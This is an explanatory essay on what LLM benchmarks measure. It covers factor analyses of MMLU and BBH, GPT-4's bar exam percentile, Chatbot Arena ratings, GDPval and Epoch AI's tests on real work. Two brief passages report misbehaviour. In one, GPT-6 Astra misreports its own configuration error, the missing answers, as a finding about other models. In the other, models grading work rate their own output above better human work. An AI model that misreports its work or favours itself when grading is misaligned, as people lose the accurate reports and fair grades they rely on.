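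Ilić and Gignac expected four separate abilities: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of specific fields. The scores did not fit this division. GSM8K, for example, correlated at 0.75 with a group of MMLU's health subjects but only 0.62 with a set of MMLU's elementary mathematics questions. The second correlation is lower partly because the mathematics set had only 51 questions, which makes its scores less reliable. Correcting both correlations for unreliability raises them to about 0.77 and 0.72, so GSM8K still appears no more closely related to the mathematics questions than to the health subjects.

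Besides the general factor, they found a smaller one shared by the knowledge and reading tests. The mathematics tests had no separate factor, and one of them had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96. MMLU's overall score therefore combines groups of subjects that behave somewhat differently. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that one general factor fitted the scores, but MMLU and GSM8K correlated more than that factor could explain, probably because MMLU contains mathematics and science questions.

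Other studies have found several factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including one for questions about specialist fields and another for graduate-level reasoning. The number depends partly on their rules for how much variance the factors should explain and on their assumption that the skills were uncorrelated, which meant the analysis could not produce two skills that usually improve together.

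*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns's master's thesis at Oxford, describes two further studies. In the first, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 34 tasks and identified three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Tests of specialist knowledge fell under comprehension, which correlated with reasoning at 0.51. The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, as they expected with so few language models. The second, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024), reduced seven benchmarks to a few underlying dimensions. The largest dimension accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the largest three together accounted for 96.7%.

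| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Three related factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Largest dimension explains about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 66%; smaller factor for knowledge and reading |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
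| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Largest dimension explains 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Krakauer and Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which has no error term and so counts variation specific to one test as shared variation. The studies also used different tests, and one with 12 tests taken mostly from MMLU is less likely to find separate abilities than one with 44 varied tasks.

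The scoring method can add to the general factor. When every test takes a model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the option letters, a small model that has trouble matching answers to letters will do badly on all the tests, whatever it knows.

### Predicting scores on BIG-bench

If many tasks depend on the same few abilities, researchers should be able to predict a model's score on one task from its scores on others. Ye and colleagues tested this with 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Each result records the model family, the number of parameters, the task, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and the score.

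They hid a random tenth of the results and trained several programs to predict them from the rest. The best program explained over 95% of the variance, with a typical error of less than 5 percentage points. This was a fairly easy test, because the training data often included the same model's score on the same task with a different number of examples. A model's score with two examples is easy to guess from its scores with one and three.

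In a harder test, the team hid all the results for certain model families on certain tasks. The program was trained on those families' results on other tasks and other families' results on those tasks, and it still explained 86% of the variance in the hidden results. This is like testing a new model family on part of BIG-bench and predicting its results on the rest.

Much of the variance in BIG-bench scores comes from differences between tasks, which can be predicted without any information about the models, so these figures are not evidence of a single ability. If all models score between 18 and 22 on one task and between 78 and 82 on another, a program that always predicts 20 for the first and 80 for the second explains more than 99% of the variance, but its predictions don't show which model is better.

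Ye and colleagues also tried predicting scores by adding a constant for each model to a constant for each task. This is a one-factor model in which every task has the same loading. Programs that could learn more complicated patterns did much better, so BIG-bench results are predictable partly because particular kinds of model do well on particular kinds of task.

The team then searched for a small set of tasks that would best predict a new model family's scores on the remaining tasks. They tried 5,000 random sets of each size, and the best set of eight tasks was as informative as BBH, which has 24 tasks by their count. Sixteen tasks picked at random also matched BBH. Sets chosen to cover different kinds of task did about as well as those found by searching.

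BBH's tasks therefore overlap a good deal and leave out much of what varies in the full collection. In one case, predictions based on BBH ranked a 2-billion-parameter Google model above a GPT-3 model that had done better on BIG-bench as a whole. Ye and colleagues point out that BBH was meant to be difficult, not representative. Because of this, a correlation of 0.96 between MMLU and BBH is weak evidence of how closely MMLU would agree with the other BIG-bench tasks. The results also come from models from 2022 or earlier, and the performance of the largest models was the hardest to predict.

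### What happens when model size is held constant

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate across models of very different sizes even when the benchmarks measure separate abilities. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. Similarly, if knowledge and reasoning both improve as models grow, the two will correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

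A partial correlation estimates what remains when size is held constant. If x and y are scores on two tests and z is model size, it is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where each r is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. Suppose both tests correlate with size at 0.8 and with each other at 0.64. The top line is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8, or zero, so among models of the same size, a high score on one test would reveal nothing about the other.

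Kearns examined this question for BBH with 4,395 openly available models, which had from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The models came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on every model. The analysis covers 19 of BBH's 23 tasks and does not include MMLU.

Kearns measured how similarly the models ranked on each pair of tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.64. It was 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects, but only 0.11 between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. For each task, Kearns then fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted the predicted scores, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

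Most of the agreement between BBH tasks remained among models of similar size. However, parameter count is only one measure of a model's resources. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2025 may have trained on far more text than one from 2023, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect general progress.

The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 doesn't prove that the tasks measure different abilities either. Correlations usually drop when the models are more alike, even if the tests measure the same ability. Suppose ability has a variance of 9 across all models, and each test adds independent error with a variance of 1. The two tests then correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among similar models, the variance of ability might be only 1, and the same tests would correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

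Krakauer's results raise the same difficulty. Across 19 models and five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, competition mathematics, hard science questions and programming), the largest dimension explained 90% of the variance. Removing the steady rise in scores over time reduced this to 77%. In a similar analysis of four of the benchmarks, the figure was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began training models for long reasoning. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised. The last group had only four models, though, and smaller differences in general ability between models could also lower the figure.

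Krakauer also removed the largest dimension from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that dimension, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. If one score is above zero, the others must average below zero. With equal weights and equal spreads, the average correlation would be exactly −0.25 whatever the models were like.

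The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative, because the arithmetic does not determine which pairs those will be. They were competition mathematics with hard science questions, and grade-school mathematics with programming. MMLU did not group with either pair.

### Whether the general factor is only a measure of size

Kearns makes the stronger claim that the general factor in studies like Ilić and Gignac's is mostly a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the BBH scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then built an alternative analysis that explicitly includes model size and allows for the curved relationship between ability and score. Its three largest factors had more even shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

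Kearns attributes the change to the inclusion of size, but a version that allowed for the curve and ignored size gave almost the same result, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14% for the three largest factors. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because of how the scores were transformed. The factors could also correlate with one another, so even three with equal shares would not rule out a general ability behind them.

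The three factors may partly sort the tasks by difficulty, not only by skill, because the smaller the factor, the larger the model size at which it starts to rise. The largest factor is strongest in tasks such as counting objects and reading a small table, the next in detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the smallest in keeping track of many changes.

Kearns's alternative also predicted the strongest models' scores on a held-out task somewhat better than Ruan and colleagues' method did. Its error was lower for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

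Many models on the leaderboard are also slight variations of one another, so the 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Ilić and Gignac kept only 591 of their initial 3,862 models for this reason. Their results were similar with larger samples, which suggests that near-copies do not change the overall pattern much, though they do make estimates look too precise.

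Another objection is that size may be a cause of ability rather than an alternative to it. Larger models are often better because their size lets them learn more. If a large model answers questions about medicine, law and logic better than a small one, its size may explain the advantage, but the advantage is still real. Holding size constant helps test whether two abilities can vary independently, but it doesn't show that the general factor is an illusion.

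### Signs that knowledge is partly separate

A general fall in correlations is weak evidence that the tests measure separate abilities. The evidence is stronger if the same change, such as an increase in model size, affects knowledge and reasoning scores differently.

*AI Cartography* (2026) looked for a difference in abilities by removing the effect of general capability from benchmark scores. The remainder still rose with model size on knowledge-heavy benchmarks, but hardly rose on BBH and GPQA's science questions. This suggests that size helps models reason mainly by making them better overall, but gives them an additional advantage in knowledge. One plausible reason is that models have to store facts in their parameters.

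Two other studies broadly agree. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models improved more consistently in knowledge than in reasoning, though larger models often differ in training data and design too. Ilić and Gignac found that their knowledge and reading factor rose with model size up to about 15 to 20 billion parameters and then levelled off, while the general factor kept rising slowly. The pattern may therefore be clearest among fairly small models.

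Reasoning may not be one ability either. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) grouped benchmarks separately for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and those with 10 to 20 billion, which limits the effect of model size. It found that performance was consistent within each kind of reasoning test but varied considerably between kinds, such as between common sense and mathematics. BBH scores were related to mathematical reasoning.

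*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a task that requires almost no knowledge. The models had to carry out the steps of a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer, by following rules in the prompt. Their scores correlated at 0.88 with their average on three advanced mathematics and science tests. The correlation with MMLU was weaker, which may be because MMLU depends more on recall. But strong models also had less room to differ on MMLU, which would also weaken the correlation.

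Two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tied on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions, but Claude led by 8 points on its knowledge questions. With 500 questions in each half, that gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison is cleaner than one between MMLU and BBH because both halves belong to the same benchmark, but it covers only one pair of models.

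These results suggest that MMLU and BBH overlap heavily but are not interchangeable. Either can separate a weak model from a much stronger one, but between two models of similar overall ability, a lead on MMLU may reflect broader knowledge that gives no advantage on BBH. The difference comes mainly from what the questions test rather than who wrote them, since half of HLE-Diamond tests knowledge even though HLE is crowdsourced.

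### How benchmarks define and sample abilities

Statistics alone cannot establish what a factor means. Researchers name factors by looking at the tasks with the highest loadings, so the names depend on what those tasks require. That depends on how the benchmark's creators defined the ability and chose the questions.

Both steps are often weak. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts. About 61% described an ability with several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring those parts separately. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to choose questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately.

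The table applies some of the review's criteria to both approaches.

| Criterion | MMLU | BIG-bench and BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of the ability | 57 named subjects, but a title that refers to "language understanding" | A separate aim for each task; the list of BBH's skills came later |
| Separate results for each part | By subject, which can mix recall with reasoning | By task, which can mix several skills |
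| No unrelated demands | Some questions require reading long passages | Some puzzles require facts about films or sport |
| Representative questions | Mostly exams that were free online | An open call, followed in BBH by rules about difficulty and scoring |
| Little reuse of existing material | Almost entirely reused | Mostly new tasks |

MMLU's subject matter is clearer than BBH's, because anyone can compare its virology questions with a virology course and see what is missing. But its subject scores don't isolate abilities, since a low score in medicine could come from missing facts, poor reasoning about a case or difficulty with the format. BBH's tasks better isolate particular operations, such as tracking a series of swaps, but no one has defined the full range of reasoning they are supposed to sample.

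The review recommends testing unrelated demands separately. For example, researchers could ask a model about the athletes in BBH's sports task before asking it to judge statements about them, and not count failures caused by missing facts as failures of reasoning. They could do the reverse for MMLU by checking whether a model that misses a medical question knows each fact the question requires.

Kazemi and colleagues planned BBEH more deliberately. They kept BBH's 23 areas and listed further skills to include, such as applying an unfamiliar rule, ignoring irrelevant details and finding mistakes in someone else's reasoning. They also added reasoning that requires a great deal of specialist knowledge, which makes BBEH a broader test but a less pure measure of reasoning.

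Only 35.2% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar. Such comparisons are most useful when they vary the format as well as the ability. Researchers could write knowledge and reasoning questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and give them to models of similar size. If scores on the two reasoning tests correlated more strongly with each other than either did with scores on the knowledge test in the same format, that would be good evidence that reasoning is a separate ability and not a by-product of how the questions are scored.

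## What the scores say about real work

Most people care about a model's knowledge or reasoning score only if it predicts how useful the model will be. An employer who reads that a model scored above 90% on MMLU wants to know whether it can review a contract or answer a customer's complaint, and MMLU includes neither task. Researchers have looked for a connection between scores and usefulness by comparing models with people on the same exams. More recently, they have tested models on requests from the public and on paid work.

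### Why an exam can license a person

A licensing exam covers only a small part of a profession. The bar exam, which most American lawyers have to pass, doesn't test whether a lawyer can calm a client, notice that a document is missing or decide when to ask a colleague for help. It is still useful because people who pass tend to have these skills. Nearly all of them went to law school, where they practised reading long documents and arguing cases while learning the rules the exam covers.

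How well an exam score predicts real work depends on how the candidate learned, and a model that learned from text may pass without the other skills that people who pass usually have. On MMLU, for example, GPT-3 scored 17.5 points higher in college medicine than in elementary mathematics, where it was about five points above guessing. Each subject has at least 100 questions, so the gap is at least about two and a half standard errors and is unlikely to be luck.

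Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 learned facts more readily than procedures. It could correctly complete a description of the order of operations, but it answered "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A teacher who heard a pupil recite the rule would normally assume the pupil could apply it to a sum this simple.

MMLU's metric also doesn't measure how confident a model is in its answers. In some subjects, GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, in 23 pairs. Accuracy counts unsure and confident wrong answers the same, but at work someone who is unsure can ask for help, while a confident mistake may go unnoticed.

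Current models no longer share GPT-3's weakness in elementary arithmetic, but that weakness shows why researchers need to check whether a model's exam results predict its other abilities, as they would for a new group of people. Few do, and Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed compared their results with a more realistic setting.

### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

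When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

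*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, an announcement from Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who ran the test, also puts GPT-4 in the 90th percentile. It reports that GPT-4 scored 75% and people averaged 68%. The 75% matches GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions alone.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source. The researchers who ran the test had mentioned the 90th percentile in a footnote to an early draft, citing a chart from a recent exam. Their description fits a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

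Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so the February group is weaker than usual. On the Illinois chart for July 2018, a score of 300 was only at the 70th percentile. Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time and with those who passed. No one publishes the full distribution of first-time scores, so Martínez assumed a bell curve and used the published average and New York's pass rate.

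| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile on the whole exam among people who passed, but the 45th fits the paper's method. Martínez estimates that about 31% of first-time test-takers score below 270, and so fail, and that GPT-4 outscored 62% of all first-time test-takers. It therefore outscored 62 − 31 = 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%.

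The written half is the least certain part of the score. Official graders use detailed marking guidelines and practise on the same 30 essays until their marks are consistent. GPT-4's essays were graded by lawyers, some of whom wrote the original study, who compared them with good sample answers published by the state of Maryland. These lawyers did not report using formal marking guidelines, and at first they knew they were grading a model. Independent lawyers who graded samples without knowing a model had written them gave marks at least as high, but apparently they had no official guidelines or training either.

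Martínez reran the multiple-choice half and got an accuracy of 75.6%, almost the same as the original study's 75.7%. But the result depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when it was simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was given tailored instructions and solved examples. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test-takers.

According to the VnExpress news report *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed, and it would still have passed unless its written score was 28 points too high. They disagree about the comparison group. Martínez has the better case, because "top 10% of test-takers" suggests a comparison with ordinary candidates, not with a group in which most people had failed before.

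None of these percentiles measures how well GPT-4 would do a lawyer's job. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark. Martínez considers the written half closer to what lawyers do, and this is where GPT-4 compared worst with people who had passed.

### Crowdworkers, raters and estimated experts

Hendrycks and colleagues give two human scores for MMLU, more than 55 points apart. The lower one, 34.5% (about 13% after correction for guessing), is the average for Amazon Mechanical Turk workers without special expertise. GPT-3 scored higher than this average, at 43.9%, which mainly shows that few people can answer questions on dozens of university subjects.

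The other figure, the 89.8% estimate for experts, combines results from separate exams with some guesses. It estimates how a panel with a top candidate for every subject would score, and no single person would come close to that in law, medicine and physics at once.

The estimated expert score of 89.8% is also not quite comparable with a model's score. Candidates in the real exams answered properly printed questions with official answer keys, whereas MMLU contains copying errors. If an estimated 6.49% of its questions are faulty and experts lost the point on all of them, they would score about 84%. They would probably score somewhere between the two figures, since they would still get some faulty questions right. GPT-4o's score of 88.7% might therefore be slightly below the experts' score or already above it.

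BIG-bench's organisers had a team of expert raters do the tasks, and reported both the average and the best rater's score on each. On BBH, the average rater scored about 68% and the best about 94%, so a model with 80% is well above the average rater and well below the best. The best score is a composite, because a different person may come first on each task. It also tends to be too high when each rater answers only a few questions, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

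Raters described as "expert" may have been beginners at some tasks, because a single team is unlikely to have included specialists in everything from chess to Persian. But they could search the web, while the models of 2022 answered from memory. The bar exam gave GPT-4 the advantage, because it had learned from a huge amount of text and human candidates cannot consult anything.

Only 32.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compare models with people. Someone deciding whether to use a model at work needs a comparison with the person who would otherwise do the job, working with their usual tools and a realistic amount of time.

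### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, gets its questions and grades from users. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Like BIG-bench, it is crowdsourced, but anyone can contribute, and the prompts are things people chose to ask a chatbot.

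To turn the votes into ratings, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. If Models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes that aren't ties. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so ratings of 1,100 and 1,000 would give the same prediction.

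The site works backward from votes to ratings. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the estimated gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 145 points with 100 votes, but narrows to between 63 and 78 with 10,000 votes and the same share. With many models, a program finds the ratings that make all the votes together most probable, so beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

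The formula gives each model the same strength for every kind of prompt. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and A should beat C 69% of the time. But C might be much better than A at programming, and users who mostly ask about programming would prefer C. The overall rating depends on the mix of prompts that visitors send, just as a micro average depends on how many questions each subject has.

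The site has no answer key, so it avoids errors in the key, but nothing checks whether an answer is right. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they may vote for a fluent wrong answer over a dull correct one. Longer answers with more formatting also tend to attract votes. The operators have since added an option that adjusts the ratings for style.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities, found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The critique also estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. A company with more of this data can tune its models to the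 kinds of prompts visitors send.

Private testing matters because the highest of several measured ratings is likely to be too high. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

The site's operators replied that any developer could test models before release and that the site published scores only for versions that became public. This answers part of the criticism, because votes cast after release gradually remove the effect of luck. But the versions may also differ in style, and the one visitors like best keeps that advantage. That version suits Chatbot Arena's visitors better, but it may not be better for people who need accurate answers.

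### MixEval: matching exam questions to real requests

*MixEval* (2024) tries to combine real requests with the inexpensive scoring of an exam. It matches each question in a collection that people asked on the web with the most similar question from existing benchmarks, including MMLU. The model answers the benchmark questions, which have known answers, and the web questions determine which subjects appear and how often.

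Choosing questions from older tests to match the mix of real requests can change how models rank. Suppose Model A scores 90% on science questions and 70% on everyday ones, while Model B scores 80% and 78%. On a test with equal numbers of each, A leads by 80% to 79%. If a tenth of real requests are about science and the rest are everyday questions, B leads by 78.2% to 72% on a test with that mix.

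MixEval's rankings correlated at 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's, and running it took about 6% of the time and cost of MMLU. But MMLU and BBH also correlate at 0.96, and almost any two broad tests agree when some of the models are much stronger than others. The correlation is therefore good evidence that MixEval can identify strong models, but weaker evidence that it can correctly rank two models that are close together.

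The matching also works only for requests that resemble a question with a short correct answer. It may pair a request for help telling a landlord about a leak with a question about tenancy law, which is on the right subject but doesn't test whether the model can write a clear and polite letter.

### Paid work as a test

OpenAI's GDPval is a set of 1,320 tasks based on the work of 44 occupations. The company picked occupations with a substantial amount of computer work from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, with an average of five people contributing to each task. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote from a customer's request and a price list. The model produces an Excel file,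 as the account manager would.

Professionals grade a model's work by comparing it with a human expert's and choosing the better one or declaring a tie. They judge presentation and style as well as accuracy. OpenAI reported that two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and that an automated grader agreed with people 66% of the time.

Disagreement of this size pulls win rates towards 50%. If we ignore ties and assume that each comparison has a right answer and that graders make independent mistakes, two graders who agree 71% of the time must each be right about 82% of the time. A model with the better work on every task would then win only about 82% of the votes, and a model with the better work on 60% of tasks would win about 56%. Much of the disagreement may be legitimate, though, since two managers can reasonably want different things from the same report.

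Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with two similar tests. APEX-Agents, from the recruitment company Mercor, has tasks created by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The Remote Labor Index, from HLE's organisers, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, mostly in design, video and other media.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
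| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Where they come from | Professionals devised them | Professionals devised them, partly to be hard for models | Real freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| How the work is graded | Experts compare it with a person's work | A model checks it against a list of facts | Experts compare it with a person's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (wins and ties) | 30% | 4% |

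These scores are ten months old, and the differences between them don't measure how much of each profession a model could do. The 74% score on GDPval includes 14 points from ties. The model just behind had a combined score of 71%, including 21 points from ties, so the gap between the two was 3 points with ties and 10 without.

The Remote Labor Index has the most realistic source of tasks, but its low scores partly reflect the tools models had. One of its test environments ran on Linux, which does not support Photoshop, so models had to use a less capable program than a freelancer would have had. As with the extraction errors on MMLU, models lost points because of how researchers ran the test.

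Real work also involves finding out what the client wants. In all three tests, the model receives a single set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. GDPval provides only the necessary files, while APEX-Agents mixes them with duplicates and unrelated projects. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues argue that most benchmarks have the same problem, since they test a model once and ignore how it interacts with people.

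Tasks that need current information can also become easier or impossible over time. More than half of GDPval's tasks depend on research, often on the web, and about 5% are written as of a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future. A later model can look up what happened, so its score may rise without any improvement in forecasting.

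Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on these tests to become more useful in practice, but mainly for self-contained tasks. They think that if models mastered all three tests, professionals would spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it. An employer might infer a stronger claim from a score of 74% against human experts.

GDPval's choice of occupations is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that selecting fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because many ordinary tasks will never justify the price of the best models. Their test leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and biology. This makes sense for tracking where expensive models will have the most effect, but a council deciding whether to use AI for its correspondence would learn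 more from GDPval.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do. In an earlier essay, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one of its researchers proposed that people regularly give models their actual work and judge the results themselves. The models failed every task in the first trial of this approach.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round in October 2026 that tested six models on 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of new studies. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

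*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet. Epoch would still have rejected or returned every submission, and someone would have had to find and fix the mistakes, so the score does not mean that either model could do 65% of the work.

The requirements also differ in importance. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report like this could meet most of the requirements for structure and presentation even though its main conclusion is wrong.

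Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate this step. Removing the task keeps the test difficult but makes the average a worse measure of how much of Epoch's work models can do. BBH similarly left out the BIG-bench tasks that models had mastered.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models. Again, none met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. But on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

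This is a direct example of two models that look equal on benchmarks but not at work, though it covers few tasks. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A true gap of only a few points would then be just about plausible. Attempting each task only once adds more random variation, because the same model may do much better or worse on a second try.

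People graded the work by hand against Epoch's own standard, so the result is meaningful for Epoch but harder to apply elsewhere. For example, Epoch marked down one of Fable 5.1's charts for being cluttered, but another employer might want the extra detail. The gap could also come from a few skills that matter unusually often in Epoch's work. The result shows that models tied on an index can still differ enough to affect which one to use, but it doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

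### What realistic grading costs

Anyone can rerun MMLU's 14,079 questions and have a program mark the answers almost instantly, but grading real work is much slower. If an expert needs an hour to compare two pieces of work, it takes 440 hours for two experts to grade one model on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks. Grading ten models would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

The extra effort makes the benchmark more realistic, but its scores are less precise. With 220 tasks, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with 0.4 points for a score near 50% on all of MMLU. Adding graders reduces the error from their disagreements but not the error from having few tasks. If the budget covers only 440 gradings, one grader on each of 440 tasks will usually give a more precise average than two graders on each of 220. At least some tasks still need a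 second grader to measure how much graders disagree.

Using a model as the grader can reduce the cost. RAND, an American research institute, found that a model with a single set of marking instructions sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. More complicated methods, such as splitting the instructions into separate criteria, generally did worse. But matching non-experts isn't enough for grading a legal memo or an engineering plan. In Epoch's November tests, models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a serious flaw in a grader.

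Organisers can limit this problem by having a judge model grade everything and asking experts to regrade a random sample. Suppose the judge gives a model's work an average of 70% over 1,000 tasks. On a random 100 of those tasks, the judge's average is 71% and the experts' is 62%. The judge therefore scores about 9 points too high, and a better estimate for all 1,000 tasks is 61%. Organisers need to repeat this check for each model they test, because the judge may overrate some models more than others.
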